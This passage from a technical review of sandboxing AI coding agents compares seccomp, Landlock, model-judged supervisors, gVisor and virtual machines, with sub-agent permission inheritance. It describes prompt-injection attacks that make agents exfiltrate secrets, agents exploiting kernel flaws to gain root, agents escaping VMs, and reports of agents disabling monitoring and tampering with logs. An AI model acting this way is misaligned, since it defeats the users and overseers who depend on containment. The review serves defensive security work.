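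Every combination lost some success and cost more to run. The loss ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, and the increase in cost from 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 167% for Grok 4.5. For two of the combinations, they also give figures for an intermediate policy that removed only administrator rights:

| Policy | GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | Grok 4.5 in Grok Build |
|---|---|---|
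| No limits | 71.9% of tasks, $13.28 | 82.0% of tasks, $46.20 |
| No administrator rights | 56.6% of tasks, $14.25 | 73.0% of tasks, $81.59 |
| Strictest policy | 53.9% of tasks, $15.41 | 74.9% of tasks, $123.49 |

The costs are for one attempt at all 89 tasks. Removing administrator rights caused most of the drop in success. The limits on files and the network lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by less than three further points and did not lower Grok 4.5's any further, although Grok 4.5 cost far more to reach the same result. If this holds for the other combinations, the kind of file and network limits that coding sandboxes impose cause relatively few additional tasks to fail.

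Some of the loss was unavoidable because seven of the 89 tasks require something that the strictest policy forbids. Another 32 were still possible, but the benchmark's own solutions no longer worked, so Davidovich and colleagues wrote new ones. Agents that failed under the policy mostly ran out of time or submitted a wrong solution, and seldom gave up early. Nobody had told them about the limits, and they saw only ordinary errors when the policy blocked an action. A harness that explained why actions were blocked might have saved some of the wasted effort.

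Joos and Pradel also used GPT-5.6 Luna. The model kept about three quarters of its success under Davidovich and colleagues' fixed policy, and about a ninth under AgentBouncer's preset rules. The tasks and harnesses differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a writable workspace is the obvious explanation for most of the gap.

### A small test of both sides

Singh and Srinivasa (2026) measured both harm and lost work in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, on a much smaller scale. Their agent did short repository tasks, some of which required it to upload a report to an approved service. The attacks used planted text meant to make the agent change protected files or send out a secret. They ran each task twice under each defence, with 110 runs in a pilot and 300 in a larger set.

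In a sandbox without network access, no attack caused observable harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in the pilot and 12 of 24 in the larger set. Every failed run needed an upload.

Singh and Srinivasa then let a program outside the sandbox send requests to the approved service. The uploads worked again, but attackers could now send secrets to the same service. Checking the content for known secrets stopped this in the pilot without blocking any harmless run, but in the larger set, two attacks still got a secret out.

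A further experiment specified exactly what a report could contain. This rule blocked the attack in both runs, but it also blocked a harmless report in both runs because its formatting was slightly different. When Singh and Srinivasa made the rule ignore such differences, the harmless report went through and the attack still failed. These results come from only a handful of runs with one model, on tasks the researchers wrote themselves, but they show that a rule can become less strict without becoming less safe if someone finds out exactly what it was blocking. The rule they changed was about content, which neither a seccomp filter nor a Landlock ruleset can restrict.

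### Why AgentSpec was strict and loose at once

AgentSpec is the only defence in Joos and Pradel's comparison that works entirely by fixed rules. According to *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent makes a payment, a rule might require the user's confirmation if the amount exceeds a limit.

The rules that Joos and Pradel tested look for suspicious patterns in the text of a command. Their success varied enormously with the route of the attack:

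| Route of the attack | Attack success rate with AgentSpec |
|---|---|
| Planted script that the task tells the agent to run | 0.00% |
| Instruction added to the task | 5.88% |
| Harmful code in the repository's tests or imports | 20.00% |
| Malicious tool | 89.41% |

Much of this comes from one very broad rule, which refuses any command that starts Python. The rule blocked all the planted scripts and most of the harmful code in repositories, but it also kept the agent from running its own small scripts and tests. As a result, 25.87% of harmless calls failed, and the agent had to submit mostly untested code.

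AgentSpec's rules could not match a malicious tool's harmful actions, because those happened inside the tool. The 10.59% of these attacks that failed did so only because AgentSpec had blocked so much ordinary work that the agent never reached the tool.

AgentSpec can ask the user about a doubtful call, but Joos and Pradel replaced these questions with automatic refusals in their test, so a real user might have allowed some of the harmless calls that were blocked. AgentSpec's designers had also tuned its rules to RedCode-Exec, the source of the test's attacks, so the rules would probably catch fewer attacks of other kinds.

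AgentSpec's rules check the text of a command before it runs, whereas seccomp and Landlock restrict what the command does as it runs. A Landlock rule protecting the system's password files would have stopped the malicious patch checker from deleting one, while still letting the agent run Python. AgentSpec's results are a good reason not to rely on patterns in command text, but they are not evidence against fixed rules in the kernel.

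### What it costs to ask a model

Of AgentBouncer's 28,167 decisions in an average task, only 7.8 reached the judge. Each of those took about 3.3 seconds and cost about $0.00048. Joos and Pradel replayed the logs to see how often AgentBouncer would have consulted the judge without its preset rules and stored decisions:

| | Questions per task | Cost of the judge | Time spent waiting for the judge |
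|---|---|---|---|
| Without preset rules or stored decisions | 28,164 | 28,164 × $0.00048 ≈ $13.52 | 28,164 × 3.3 s ≈ 25.8 hours |
| With both | 7.8 | 7.8 × $0.00048 ≈ $0.0037 | 7.8 × 3.3 s ≈ 26 seconds |

The paper's totals for the first row, about $13 and 25.5 hours, differ slightly because they were calculated from unrounded figures. The unprotected agent needed about a minute and less than one cent per task, so asking the judge about everything would have cost roughly 1,400 times as much as running the agent. This makes the judge impractical unless fixed rules decide some requests first.

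AgentBouncer added 47 seconds (79%) and $0.0036 (38%) to each task. The judge accounts for about 26 of those seconds. If the rest came from pausing system calls and passing them to another program, each decision took about 0.75 milliseconds, far longer than a seccomp filter, which needs only a few instructions. Some of the increase may also be due to chance, since an agent doesn't take the same steps in every run.

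An extra 47 seconds hardly matters for a job that runs overnight, but a developer waiting for a small fix will notice it. AgentSentinel was much slower, querying its model 63.7 times per task and more than quadrupling both time and cost. AgentSpec's supervision added no model costs and no measurable delay.

To make AgentBouncer faster, Joos and Pradel suggest adding preset rules or using a quicker model as the judge.

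### How many rules someone can write in advance

Zheng and colleagues, who built ActPlane, offer a different kind of evidence against fixed rules. They collected the standing instructions for agents in 64 popular software projects and split them into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 told the agent to do or avoid something, and 1,127 of those concerned effects that software could observe. Zheng and colleagues then sorted the 1,127 rules by what one would need to know to enforce them:

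| What one needs to know | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the rule itself | 26.4% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Something about the project | 64.2% | Run the full test suite before committing |
| Something about the current task | 9.4% | Do not update dependencies without approval |

They conclude that a fixed set of rules can cover only the first row. The kernel can't enforce even all of that row, because many of its rules are about the content of files, such as which keyword to use when declaring a variable in JavaScript. Only 607 of the 1,127 rules concern operations that ActPlane can check in the kernel, and I estimate from their percentages that only about 80 of those can be enforced as written.

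The middle row is much less of a problem for fixed policies than this conclusion implies. A project's test command and the location of its source files rarely change between tasks. A developer, or a model whose work the developer checks, can look them up once and write them into a policy before the agent starts. That policy would be specific to the project but still fixed. Only the 9.4% in the last row need a decision that depends on the task. Rules about the order of events still need something like ActPlane, even when every detail is known in advance.

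The survey is also weaker evidence about containment than about good conduct. Most of these instructions aim to improve the agent's work. An agent that commits without running the tests may leave a bug behind, but it has not stolen a key or damaged the machine. The instructions are also vague partly because they were written for a reader who could fill in the gaps, so a missing command isn't necessarily hard to specify. Rules for containment tend to be more concrete and more alike across projects. For example, test commands differ between projects, but hardly any coding task needs to read the user's SSH keys.

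### What users do when a sandbox blocks too much

A strict policy protects only the sessions where it is switched on. Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

 

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or could have done so. In 41 of them, a poorly fitting sandbox configuration played a part. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds or access to the graphics processor. The harness then offered to run the command again without the sandbox, and after repeated offers some users turned the sandbox off. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The reports come from people with complaints, so they don't show how common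 these problems are.

Anthropic's usage figures give some idea of the scale, although they concern permission prompts and not the sandbox itself. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. The share of users with a standing rule that approves shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that these "always allow" choices silently widen what the agent may do.

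Other users keep the prompts but stop reading them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their care in such surveys. Anthropic's experiment also suggests this, because most of its paid testers approved a dangerous command.

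A sandbox can make people less careful. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant a permission in an isolated environment, and three interviewees paid less attention to requests there. This is sensible if the sandbox is as strict as they believe, but many sandboxes let commands read almost every file on the machine.

Security can suffer greatly when users switch off a strict policy. Suppose a fixed policy stops every attack, but users switch it off in a quarter of sessions. If attacks are spread evenly, about 25% of them succeed, which is more than twice AgentBouncer's rate. A slightly looser policy that people leave on would be safer. The same applies to AgentBouncer, since users who dislike the delay can switch it off too.

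A looser policy carries less risk if mistakes are reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them and asks only about sensitive accesses. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without it (99%), and users had to answer fewer questions. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. YoloFS can reverse damage inside the project, which most coding sandboxes don't prevent because the agent normally has permission to write there. The harm stayed inside the project in 58% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined. YoloFS cannot help once a secret has left the machine, as happened in 17% of those cases, so limits on reading credentials and using the network are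 still needed to prevent leaks.

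## What a sub-agent inherits from its parent

Almost all the tests described so far involved a single agent. When an agent hands parts of its task to sub-agents, someone has to decide what each of them may do. On Linux, part of this is already decided, because a child process keeps every seccomp and Landlock limit of the process that started it. This makes sub-agents fairly safe to create, but makes it hard to give them different rights.

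### Separate processes and separate conversations

A harness can run a sub-agent as a separate process or as another conversation with the model inside the harness's existing process. The kernel can set different limits for separate processes, but it cannot distinguish conversations within one process because their system calls come from the same program. A harness could run each conversation in a thread with its own limits, since Linux attaches filters and rulesets to threads. But threads in one process share memory, so these limits would do little against hostile code.

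Shell commands are easier, because each one runs in a new process and the harness can identify which conversation requested it. Suppose one sub-agent reviews code and another installs packages, both inside the same harness process. When the reviewer requests a command, the harness creates a child process, applies the reviewer's rules to it and only then calls `execve` to start the command. It does the same for the installer with different rules. Sandlock supports this arrangement without changing the agent's loop. Wang and Zheng also recommend it for tool servers, which are long-running programs that offer tools to agents. The server would run each tool call in a separate child process, under rules written for that tool.

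The kernel provides no such protection for tools that run inside the harness process. If the reviewer uses a built-in file editor, only the harness's code can restrict the reviewer more tightly than the installer. Claude Code sets limits of this kind by giving each sub-agent its own tools and permissions. Leaving out the shell is a strong limit. A sub-agent that has the shell can do anything the shell's sandbox and permission rules allow, even if its instructions are narrower.

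A supervisor also has to identify which agent's command made each system call. The harness reports to AgentBouncer when each tool call starts and ends, which is enough for one agent. If two sub-agents run commands at once, the times overlap, and the supervisor has to trace each paused system call up the process tree to the command behind it. Zhang (2026) similarly points out in *Agent libOS*, a paper on a runtime for long-lived agents, that isolating the host does not by itself show which agent caused an effect.

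### Limits that only accumulate

Inherited seccomp filters and Landlock rulesets survive `execve`, so a child cannot remove them by starting another program. In a 2026 talk, *seccomp listeners for nested containers*, Mikhalitsyn points out that even a privileged user cannot change a filter once the kernel has loaded it. Each new Landlock ruleset adds another layer, and the Linux kernel documentation describes the result as the intersection of the existing constraints and the new ruleset.

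If *P* is the set of actions open to the parent and *R* is the set that the child's own rules allow, the child's rights are

*C = P ∩ R*

A grandchild with rules *R′* has the permissions *P ∩ R ∩ R′*. If the parent cannot reach the network, a child cannot connect to the package registry, even if the child's own rules list it.

An agent hijacked by prompt injection can start any number of sub-agents with any instructions, but none of them will escape the kernel limits on the agent itself. However, a sub-agent starts with copies of its parent's handles to open files and connections, and rules added later don't close them. The harness should close any handles the sub-agent doesn't need before starting its program.

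### Why the parent ends up with everyone's rights

Inheritance becomes a problem when the children need different things. Suppose an agent working on a JavaScript project starts a package installer, a test runner and a browser:

| Child | Network | Files | Special system calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package installer | The package registry | Writes to `node_modules` and its cache | None |
| Test runner | The same machine | Reads the test database's password, writes temporary files | None |
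| Browser | A trial version of the website | Writes to its own profile directory | Calls that create namespaces, for Chromium's own sandbox |

Let *N* be the set of rights that a child needs. The child works only if *N ⊆ P ∩ R*, so the parent's rights have to include the needs of all three:

*N(installer) ∪ N(tests) ∪ N(browser) ⊆ P*

The parent must therefore be able to reach the registry, read the password and create namespaces, although it does none of these things itself. Its own work may require little more than reading the project and contacting the model. The parent thus has the broadest rights and is also the agent most exposed to manipulation, because its model reads issue descriptions and the children's reports, where injected instructions are likely to arrive.

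The combined permissions can be more dangerous than those of any one child. The parent can read the password and send it to an outside website. The test runner can read the password but cannot send it outside the machine, and the browser can reach an outside website but cannot read the password.

Careful ordering helps a little. For example, the parent can give up access to the registry once the installer has started. But it can't regain that access, so if the tests reveal a missing package, the parent can't install it.

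### A launcher outside the sandbox

A better solution is for the parent to ask a launcher, a program outside the sandbox that has kept its own rights, to start the children. The launcher starts each child with that child's rules. Because the child descends from the launcher, its rights are *L ∩ R*, where *L* is the launcher's rights, and the parent's limits do not apply to it. The kernel can then confine the parent to reading the project and contacting the model and the launcher. A harness that runs outside the sandbox and confines each shell command separately is already a launcher of this kind.

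Scarab's *seccomp-BPF*, part of the documentation for a system that runs agents, describes a launcher that gives each agent a fixed profile. A background program called `agentd` builds a filter from the agent's trust level and declared capabilities:

| Trust level | Main system calls allowed |
|---|---|
| Untrusted | Reading and writing open files, managing memory, exiting |
| Sandboxed | Also opening files, with network calls only if the agent's network policy permits them |
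| Trusted | Also network calls |
| Privileged | Nearly everything except calls that modify the kernel |

The levels can vary with an agent's capabilities. An agent with `sandbox.exec` also gets `clone` and `execve`, so that it can start sandboxed children. `agentd` applies the filter before the agent's program starts, and the kernel alone enforces it after that. The published list for untrusted agents has no `execve`, but a filter applied that early must allow the `execve` that starts the program, so the real filter presumably has at least one more entry.

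A launcher also removes the guarantee that a child can do no more than its parent. A hijacked parent may try to obtain through a request what it cannot do itself, so the launcher has to check several things:

- **The sender.** The launcher should get the sender's identity from the kernel, because a message can contain any name.
- **The rights.** If *T* is the ceiling for the whole task, the launcher should require *R ⊆ T*. The user or harness should set *T* before the parent reads anything untrusted.
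- **The command.** The arguments may contain a secret that a child with network access could send out. The environment variables matter too, since some of them change which code a program loads.
- **Open files and connections.** The child should receive only the ones it needs.
- **The budget.** Without limits on number, time and cost, a confused parent could start children indefinitely.

Approving a program by name is not enough, because a test runner executes project code that the parent may have just edited. Its rights have to be safe for any code the parent could write. The installer can also read anything the parent writes into the project, so a parent that can read a secret can pass it to a child with network access. Keeping secrets from that child therefore works only if the parent cannot read them either.

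Zhang's Agent libOS makes similar checks for every operation. It admits a request *r* from agent *p* only if

*live(p) ∧ capability(p, r) ∧ ceiling(p, r) ∧ approval(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r)*

An operation is allowed only if the agent is still active, it holds a permission for the resource, the task's ceiling covers the operation, a fixed policy or a person approves, enough budget remains, and the operation goes through a function that the runtime controls. A person's approval cannot make up for a missing permission. An agent can pass a permission to a child unchanged or narrowed, but never widened.

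That last rule partly brings back the original problem, since a parent must hold a permission before it can delegate it. The host program can avoid this by granting the permission directly to the child. In Zhang's own tests of 33 tasks, the runtime allowed none of 119 possible unauthorised effects and refused none of 119 permitted operations. The runtime checks only what passes through it, and Zhang does not present it as a kernel-grade sandbox. A separate tool server runs as an ordinary program under the host's account, so it still needs operating-system limits.

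### How deeply sandboxes can nest

A sub-agent may want to confine its own children, or a developer may run a sandboxed agent inside another sandbox. Linux allows this within limits that differ by mechanism:

| What the inner sandbox adds | Limit |
|---|---|
| A seccomp filter | A thread's filters can have 32,768 instructions in total |
| A Landlock ruleset | A process can have 16 |
| A seccomp supervisor | One in any chain of inherited filters, at least up to Linux 7.1 |
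| A user namespace | The outer sandbox may refuse it, as Docker's default profile does |

Agents are unlikely to reach the limit on filters, since more than two thousand copies of the ten-line socket filter would fit within it. The limit of sixteen Landlock rulesets is also enough if the harness, the sub-agent and the command each add one. A long-lived agent that tightened its rules after every step could run out, because it cannot remove old rulesets. An outside launcher avoids this, since each new child starts with only the launcher's rulesets.

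Developers should test nesting on the kernels they use. In October 2026, Linux kernel developers fixed a bug in a test version of Linux 7.3 that appeared only when a process applied a second Landlock ruleset. On kernels built with one version of the Clang compiler, the bug triggered a false warning about a memory error.

#### Why a second supervisor fails

The limit on supervisors is the most awkward one for agents. If an agent supervised by Sandlock tries to install another supervisor for its sub-agent, the kernel refuses with a "busy" error. Container software has the same problem. According to a 2025 Linux Plumbers Conference abstract, container runtimes often turn off their own listeners when they detect that they are already confined. That may be acceptable for a convenience feature, but an agent sandbox that did the same would lose part of its protection.

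The "continue" reply makes it difficult to nest supervisors. Suppose an outer supervisor guards the whole agent and an inner one guards a sub-agent, and both of their filters pause the same `connect` call. If the inner supervisor replied "continue" and the kernel executed the call at once, the outer supervisor would have no chance to refuse it. Mikhalitsyn's patch series from December 2025, *[PATCH v3 0/7] seccomp*, proposes that the kernel consult the supervisors in turn, starting with the innermost, and execute the call only if none refuses.

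In January 2026, Mikhalitsyn planned to fix a related oddity separately and then resend the patch series. Kees Cook (2026), who maintains seccomp, welcomed the separate fix on the kernel mailing list. But Cook's seccomp update for Linux 7.1, sent in April, only changed a test. In Linux 7.1.1, the kernel file that defines seccomp's interface had not changed since July 2023, so nested supervisors were still impossible. Linux 7.3 was in its final round of testing in October 2026. On kernels newer than 7.1.1, a program can check whether nesting works by trying to install a second listener.

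Many harnesses don't need a second supervisor. *[PATCH v3 6/7] seccomp*, the documentation patch in Mikhalitsyn's series, shows that paused calls from a process and its children arrive at the same listener. One supervisor can therefore look up the process behind each call and apply the rules for that sub-agent. Sandlock passes the IDs of the process and its parent to the developer's policy function. Using one supervisor works only if the same developer controls the supervisor and the harness, or if the two programs have an agreed way to exchange rules.

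New features can also disrupt how filters combine. A proposal from July 2026 would let a supervisor rewrite the arguments of a paused call before the kernel continues it. The filters would have checked only the original arguments, so a supervisor inside a container could turn a permitted call into one that an outer filter would have blocked. *[PATCH v6 6/8] seccomp* (Cong Wang, 2026) prevents this by making the kernel check the rewritten call against the outer filters.

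#### Sandboxes that need user namespaces

Bubblewrap fails inside a default Docker container because it needs to create new namespaces, so a harness running there cannot use it to give each sub-agent its own sandbox. Running Docker without administrator rights does not avoid the dependency on namespaces. Wang and Zheng note that this mode also needs user namespaces, along with a prepared list of user IDs.

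Sandlock needs no namespaces, so it is better suited to running inside a container. It still has to install a seccomp filter, but OpenShell's filter blocks this. Inside OpenShell, a sub-agent's extra limits would have to come from Landlock or OpenShell's supervisor.

### ActPlane's hierarchy of rules

ActPlane, whose kernel rules can depend on earlier events, has inheritance built into its policy. Each group of processes belongs to a domain, and a child domain keeps all of its parent's rules:

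*policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)*

An added rule can block an action, end a process or send the agent a message, but it cannot grant a permission. A sub-agent's permissions can therefore stay the same or shrink, but never exceed its parent's. A parent could forbid one sub-agent from writing outside `docs` and another from using the network. Each rule would apply only to that sub-agent and its descendants, so neither sub-agent could interfere with the other.

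An agent can add rules during the run, but the kernel rejects any that would weaken an inherited rule, even indirectly. For example, if an inherited rule allows a commit only after a passing test, a sub-agent cannot add a label that makes some other event count as the test.

Zheng and colleagues tried this on 21 coding tasks. An agent wrote the first rules from each task description, then refined them for the sub-agent doing the work as reports of violations came in. It made 110 changes, about five per task. In a separate timing test, a new rule took 26 microseconds on average to reach the kernel, so frequent changes add little delay. The experiment does not show how much the changes helped, because ActPlane was not tested with the first rules alone. With ActPlane, scores for implementation and testing were 9.7 points higher than without enforcement, but scores for compliance were only 2.8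 points higher.

If an attacker takes over a sub-agent, only the rules that ActPlane loaded before the sub-agent started are sure to hold, so a parent should finish a sub-agent's rules before starting it. A parent that is already hijacked may give its sub-agent no useful rules, but the user's original rules still apply to both.

An agent that reads many sensitive files during a long task may accumulate so many data labels that it can do very little. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh process that doesn't inherit the labels. This is sensible only if the trusted part of the harness starts that process and controls what it receives. Otherwise the agent could pass a secret to a process that has no record of where the secret came from.

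### Stages that separate private data from the network

Sandlock can also divide a task into stages connected by pipes, which pass each stage's output to the next. Each stage is a separate process tree with its own rules. In Wang and Zheng's example, the first stage reads a private file and passes the text to a second stage, which converts it to capitals. The second stage cannot open the private directory, so even if an attacker took it over, it could read only what arrived through the pipe. One of Sandlock's ten short tests confirmed that a stage without access to a directory could not read it, although a neighbouring stage could.

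Splitting an agent into stages is meant to avoid what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An ordinary agent often has all three. With stages, the part that reads untrusted web pages can run without network access of its own, and the part with network access never receives those pages. The developer has to choose a division that suits the task, because Sandlock enforces the rules but cannot check whether they separate the right things.

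Sandlock does not check the data that passes between stages. Suppose a user wants a public summary of a private error log. The first stage reads the log and writes the summary but has no network access, and the second posts the summary but cannot open the log. If an injected instruction in the log makes the first stage include a password in the summary, the second stage will post it, even though both stages have followed their rules.

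Agent libOS addresses this by keeping labels on messages between agents. A summary of a private log stays labeled private when a child passes it to its parent or to another child, and the runtime checks the recipient before delivery. Sending the summary outside may require a person to give one-time approval for that exact text and destination. This closes the gap in the example, as long as the person notices the password. But harmless summaries also need approval, so people could start approving them carelessly, as they do with other permission prompts.

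A sub-agent's report can also put its parent at risk. A sub-agent that reads a hostile web page may have almost no rights, but its report can carry the page's instructions to a parent that has many more. Where the task permits, the harness can reduce this risk by accepting only a fixed form of answer, such as whether the tests passed and how many failed.

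## Whether either kind of policy is enough on a shared kernel

The Linux kernel enforces seccomp filters, Landlock rulesets and ActPlane's rules. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can gain full control of the machine and escape these rules. A context-dependent policy fails in the same way, because its supervisor is an ordinary process on the same kernel. An attacker who controls the kernel can read the supervisor's memory, change its answers or stop it.

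gVisor is a sandbox that handles system calls outside the host kernel. Its developers object that a program in any sandbox built only from Linux's own mechanisms is "only one system call away from host compromise".

Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI Research* that in November 2026, OpenAI's agents produced working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws at about $1,280 each. All the flaws let a program already running on a machine gain more privileges, and an agent's commands are already running there. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* adds that the same run generated patches, but a patch protects only the machines that install it.

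Agents have also exploited kernel flaws outside research. *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's agents had used one to gain privileges on the company's machines. iximiuz Labs, a training site for container software, lists five flaws from the past 6 to 12 months that could let a program break out of a container. One is Copy Fail, which led Docker to change its default profile.

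### What a seccomp profile still contributes

A program usually reaches a kernel flaw through particular system calls. If the profile blocks a call, the program cannot use that call to reach any flaw, including undiscovered ones. It may still reach the same code through another call, as `socketcall` allowed with Copy Fail.

Docker publishes a list of kernel flaws that containers can't exploit under its default settings. One entry names 14 flaws from 2013 to 2016 that came with user namespaces, which the default profile stops a container from creating. *Container Hardening* (Frazelle, 2017) points out that the profile did not block Dirty Cow, a well-known flaw from 2016.

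Nobody appears to have published the share of known kernel flaws that Docker's default profile makes unreachable. Docker lists only a sample, and Ghavamnia and colleagues' 2020 count of 25 flaws is not a share of all known flaws. Even a high share would be limited reassurance, because an attacker needs only one flaw that can be reached through a permitted call. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) counts 361 system calls that the profile in Docker 29.5.2 allows unconditionally.

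Refusing new namespaces seems to be one of the profile's most useful restrictions. Edera's *Sysbox Increases Kernel Attack Surface By 267 Percent* compares an ordinary Docker container with one run by Sysbox, which lets containers create namespaces. The Docker container could perform 9 of 40 kernel operations, and the Sysbox container 33. Edera sells a competing product and chose the operations, so the numbers don't measure risk directly, but they suggest that allowing namespaces for bubblewrap or Chromium exposes much more of the kernel.

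A policy that tracks earlier calls could block some attacks that a seccomp filter cannot. *From Hypervisor to Container* describes a filter that checks sequences of calls against 471 patterns from 106 exploit programs. The patterns could stop 60% to 86% of the exploits that Confine's profiles missed, though an attacker who knew them might be able to avoid them. A language model that judges actions by the user's task would probably help less, since each call in a kernel exploit can look ordinary.

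### gVisor: a second kernel in user space

gVisor intercepts each system call from the agent's programs, by default with seccomp-BPF, and passes it to a process called the Sentry, which acts as the sandbox's kernel. The host kernel never carries out the program's call itself. If a program calls `getpid` to get its process ID, the Sentry returns the ID from its own table without querying the host.

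Some requests do need the host. When two programs in the sandbox exchange data through a pipe, the Sentry may call the host kernel to make one wait for the other. A separate helper process, the Gofer, gives the Sentry access to files.

The Sentry runs under its own tight seccomp profile, which normally prevents it from starting programs or opening network connections. To reach the host, an attacker would have to exploit a flaw in the Sentry and then a flaw in the host kernel, using only the few system calls the profile allows. The Sentry shares no code with the host kernel and is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors that cause kernel flaws.

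This design avoids much of the trouble that large libraries cause for seccomp profiles, because the profile has to cover only the Sentry, whose developers know which system calls it needs. If an agent installs NumPy halfway through a task, the profile can stay the same, although the Sentry must support the calls that NumPy makes.

That support is gVisor's main weakness, because its developers have to reimplement every kernel feature that programs use. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 software tests both with and without gVisor. They then fixed many of the problems that they found:

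| Collection of tests | Cases | Passed without gVisor | Passed with gVisor before fixes | Passed with gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten collections | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100.00% | 99.60% | 100.00% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |

The low scores on Multi-SWE-RL are mostly due to an unfinished test setup at Tencent. Before the fixes, gVisor lacked the call `copy_file_range`, and a bug made the terminal program tmux use almost a full processor core. The results after the fixes are encouraging, but Tan and colleagues repaired failures from these same collections, so other software may still run into gaps in gVisor.

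System calls are also slower under gVisor. The pass rates don't measure this delay, but it made some timing errors in build tools more frequent. One Android project often failed to build under gVisor, though it also failed in five of seven runs without it.

### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. The host's hypervisor uses processor features to keep the guest separate from the rest of the machine. If an agent's command exploits the guest kernel, it gains control of the guest only. To reach the host, the command must also exploit a second flaw, in the hypervisor or its supporting software. Firecracker is a program that runs small virtual machines, often called microVMs.

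E2B, which runs each customer's sandbox in its own Firecracker virtual machine, reports that Copy Fail did not put customers' sandboxes at risk from each other. *Dirty Frag* (2026), a post by another vendor, describes a test of a different kernel flaw, where the attacking program had more privileges in the virtual machine than in a container but still could not reach the host. Both companies sell this kind of isolation, but the results are what one would expect from separate kernels.

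Virtual machines can fail too. Abdollahi and colleagues cite agents that escaped from them through configuration mistakes and software bugs. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that the code that imitates hardware devices for a guest can be more complex than a simple system call.

Virtual machines are usually criticized for their start-up time. Wang and Zheng report about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, compared with about 6 for Sandlock. A harness that started a new Firecracker machine for each of sixty commands would wait about six seconds in total, compared with a tenth of a second if it kept one machine for the whole task. Memory may be the bigger problem when a company runs thousands of agents, because each machine reserves its own memory and boots a full kernel. Tan and colleagues also chose gVisor because it runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, whereas they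 say microVMs need physical servers.

### Airlock: two virtual machines

A virtual machine protects the policy less well if the supervisor runs inside it with the agent, because an agent that took over the guest kernel could change the supervisor's rules and delete its logs. Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits have found agents disabling monitoring and tampering with logs.

The Airlock system puts the agent in one virtual machine and the supervisor in another. The processor protects each machine's memory from the host, and the machines share only a small region of memory for exchanging requests. The agent's machine has no disk or network connection that it can use independently. Airlock builds on OpenShell, so seccomp still intercepts each socket call and the supervisor still opens the permitted connections, but from its own machine. The agent receives only fake credentials, which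 the supervisor replaces with real ones in requests to approved services.

An agent that controlled its own kernel could bypass the seccomp filter, but it could still reach the network only through the supervisor's machine. File requests also go through that machine. Airlock keeps Landlock inside the agent's machine as an additional layer.

No commercial processor with the required Arm features was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured speed on a development board that approximates them. They compared Airlock with a single virtual machine:

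| Measure | Change with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Most file operations | At most 14% worse |
| Small writes that each wait for the disk | 35% lower throughput |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 12% faster |
| Socket throughput | 51% to 70% lower |
| Local processing during agent tasks | 33% longer |
| Whole agent tasks | 7% longer |

Abdollahi and colleagues say file performance and small-message latency worsened by under 15%, but that figure leaves out the small writes. An agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, so even the large drop in socket throughput had little effect on the 12 tasks they tested. They did not check whether the agent's answers were correct. An optional tamper-proof log added another 4% to the running time, mostly because each new encrypted web connection has to wait for the log to record it.

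Airlock still depends on software, because the supervisor's machine has its own Linux kernel and must safely handle requests from a hostile agent. But the agent can reach that machine only through one virtual device for files and one for network traffic, a far narrower interface than the full set of system calls.

### What a virtual machine does not decide

None of these boundaries controls which files the agent may send to which permitted website. Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, yet files could still leave through a permitted service. gVisor's developers acknowledge that an attacker inside the sandbox can use anything the sandbox is allowed to access, and Airlock's guarantees do not cover misuse of permitted services.

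The virtual machine therefore needs a policy at its boundary. A fixed list can limit which hosts the machine can contact, but Wang and Zheng point out that an attacker's service may share an address and port with a permitted one. A proxy that reads web requests can distinguish the two services. Whether an upload is acceptable may still depend on what the user asked for, so a context-dependent policy is useful.

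AgentBouncer's judge could work at this edge, since it already receives web requests from a proxy. The proxy would check and forward its own copy of each request, so a program in the guest could not change the request after the check. But the proxy would have no record of which command sent the request or which files that command had read. The harness could identify the command, but a trustworthy record of file access would have to come from outside the guest, as it does in Airlock.

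Sandlock is for a developer's own computer, where quick start-up matters and administrator rights may be unavailable. It is reasonable protection there against careless agents and ordinary malicious packages. Wang and Zheng accept that it is not meant to confine hostile code from many customers on one machine, for which they write that "a microVM remains the right answer". A developer whose machine holds valuable credentials should also consider a virtual machine, especially if kernel patches arrive late.

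### A broader profile inside a stronger boundary

When the guest kernel is no longer the main barrier, the rules inside the virtual machine can be much looser:

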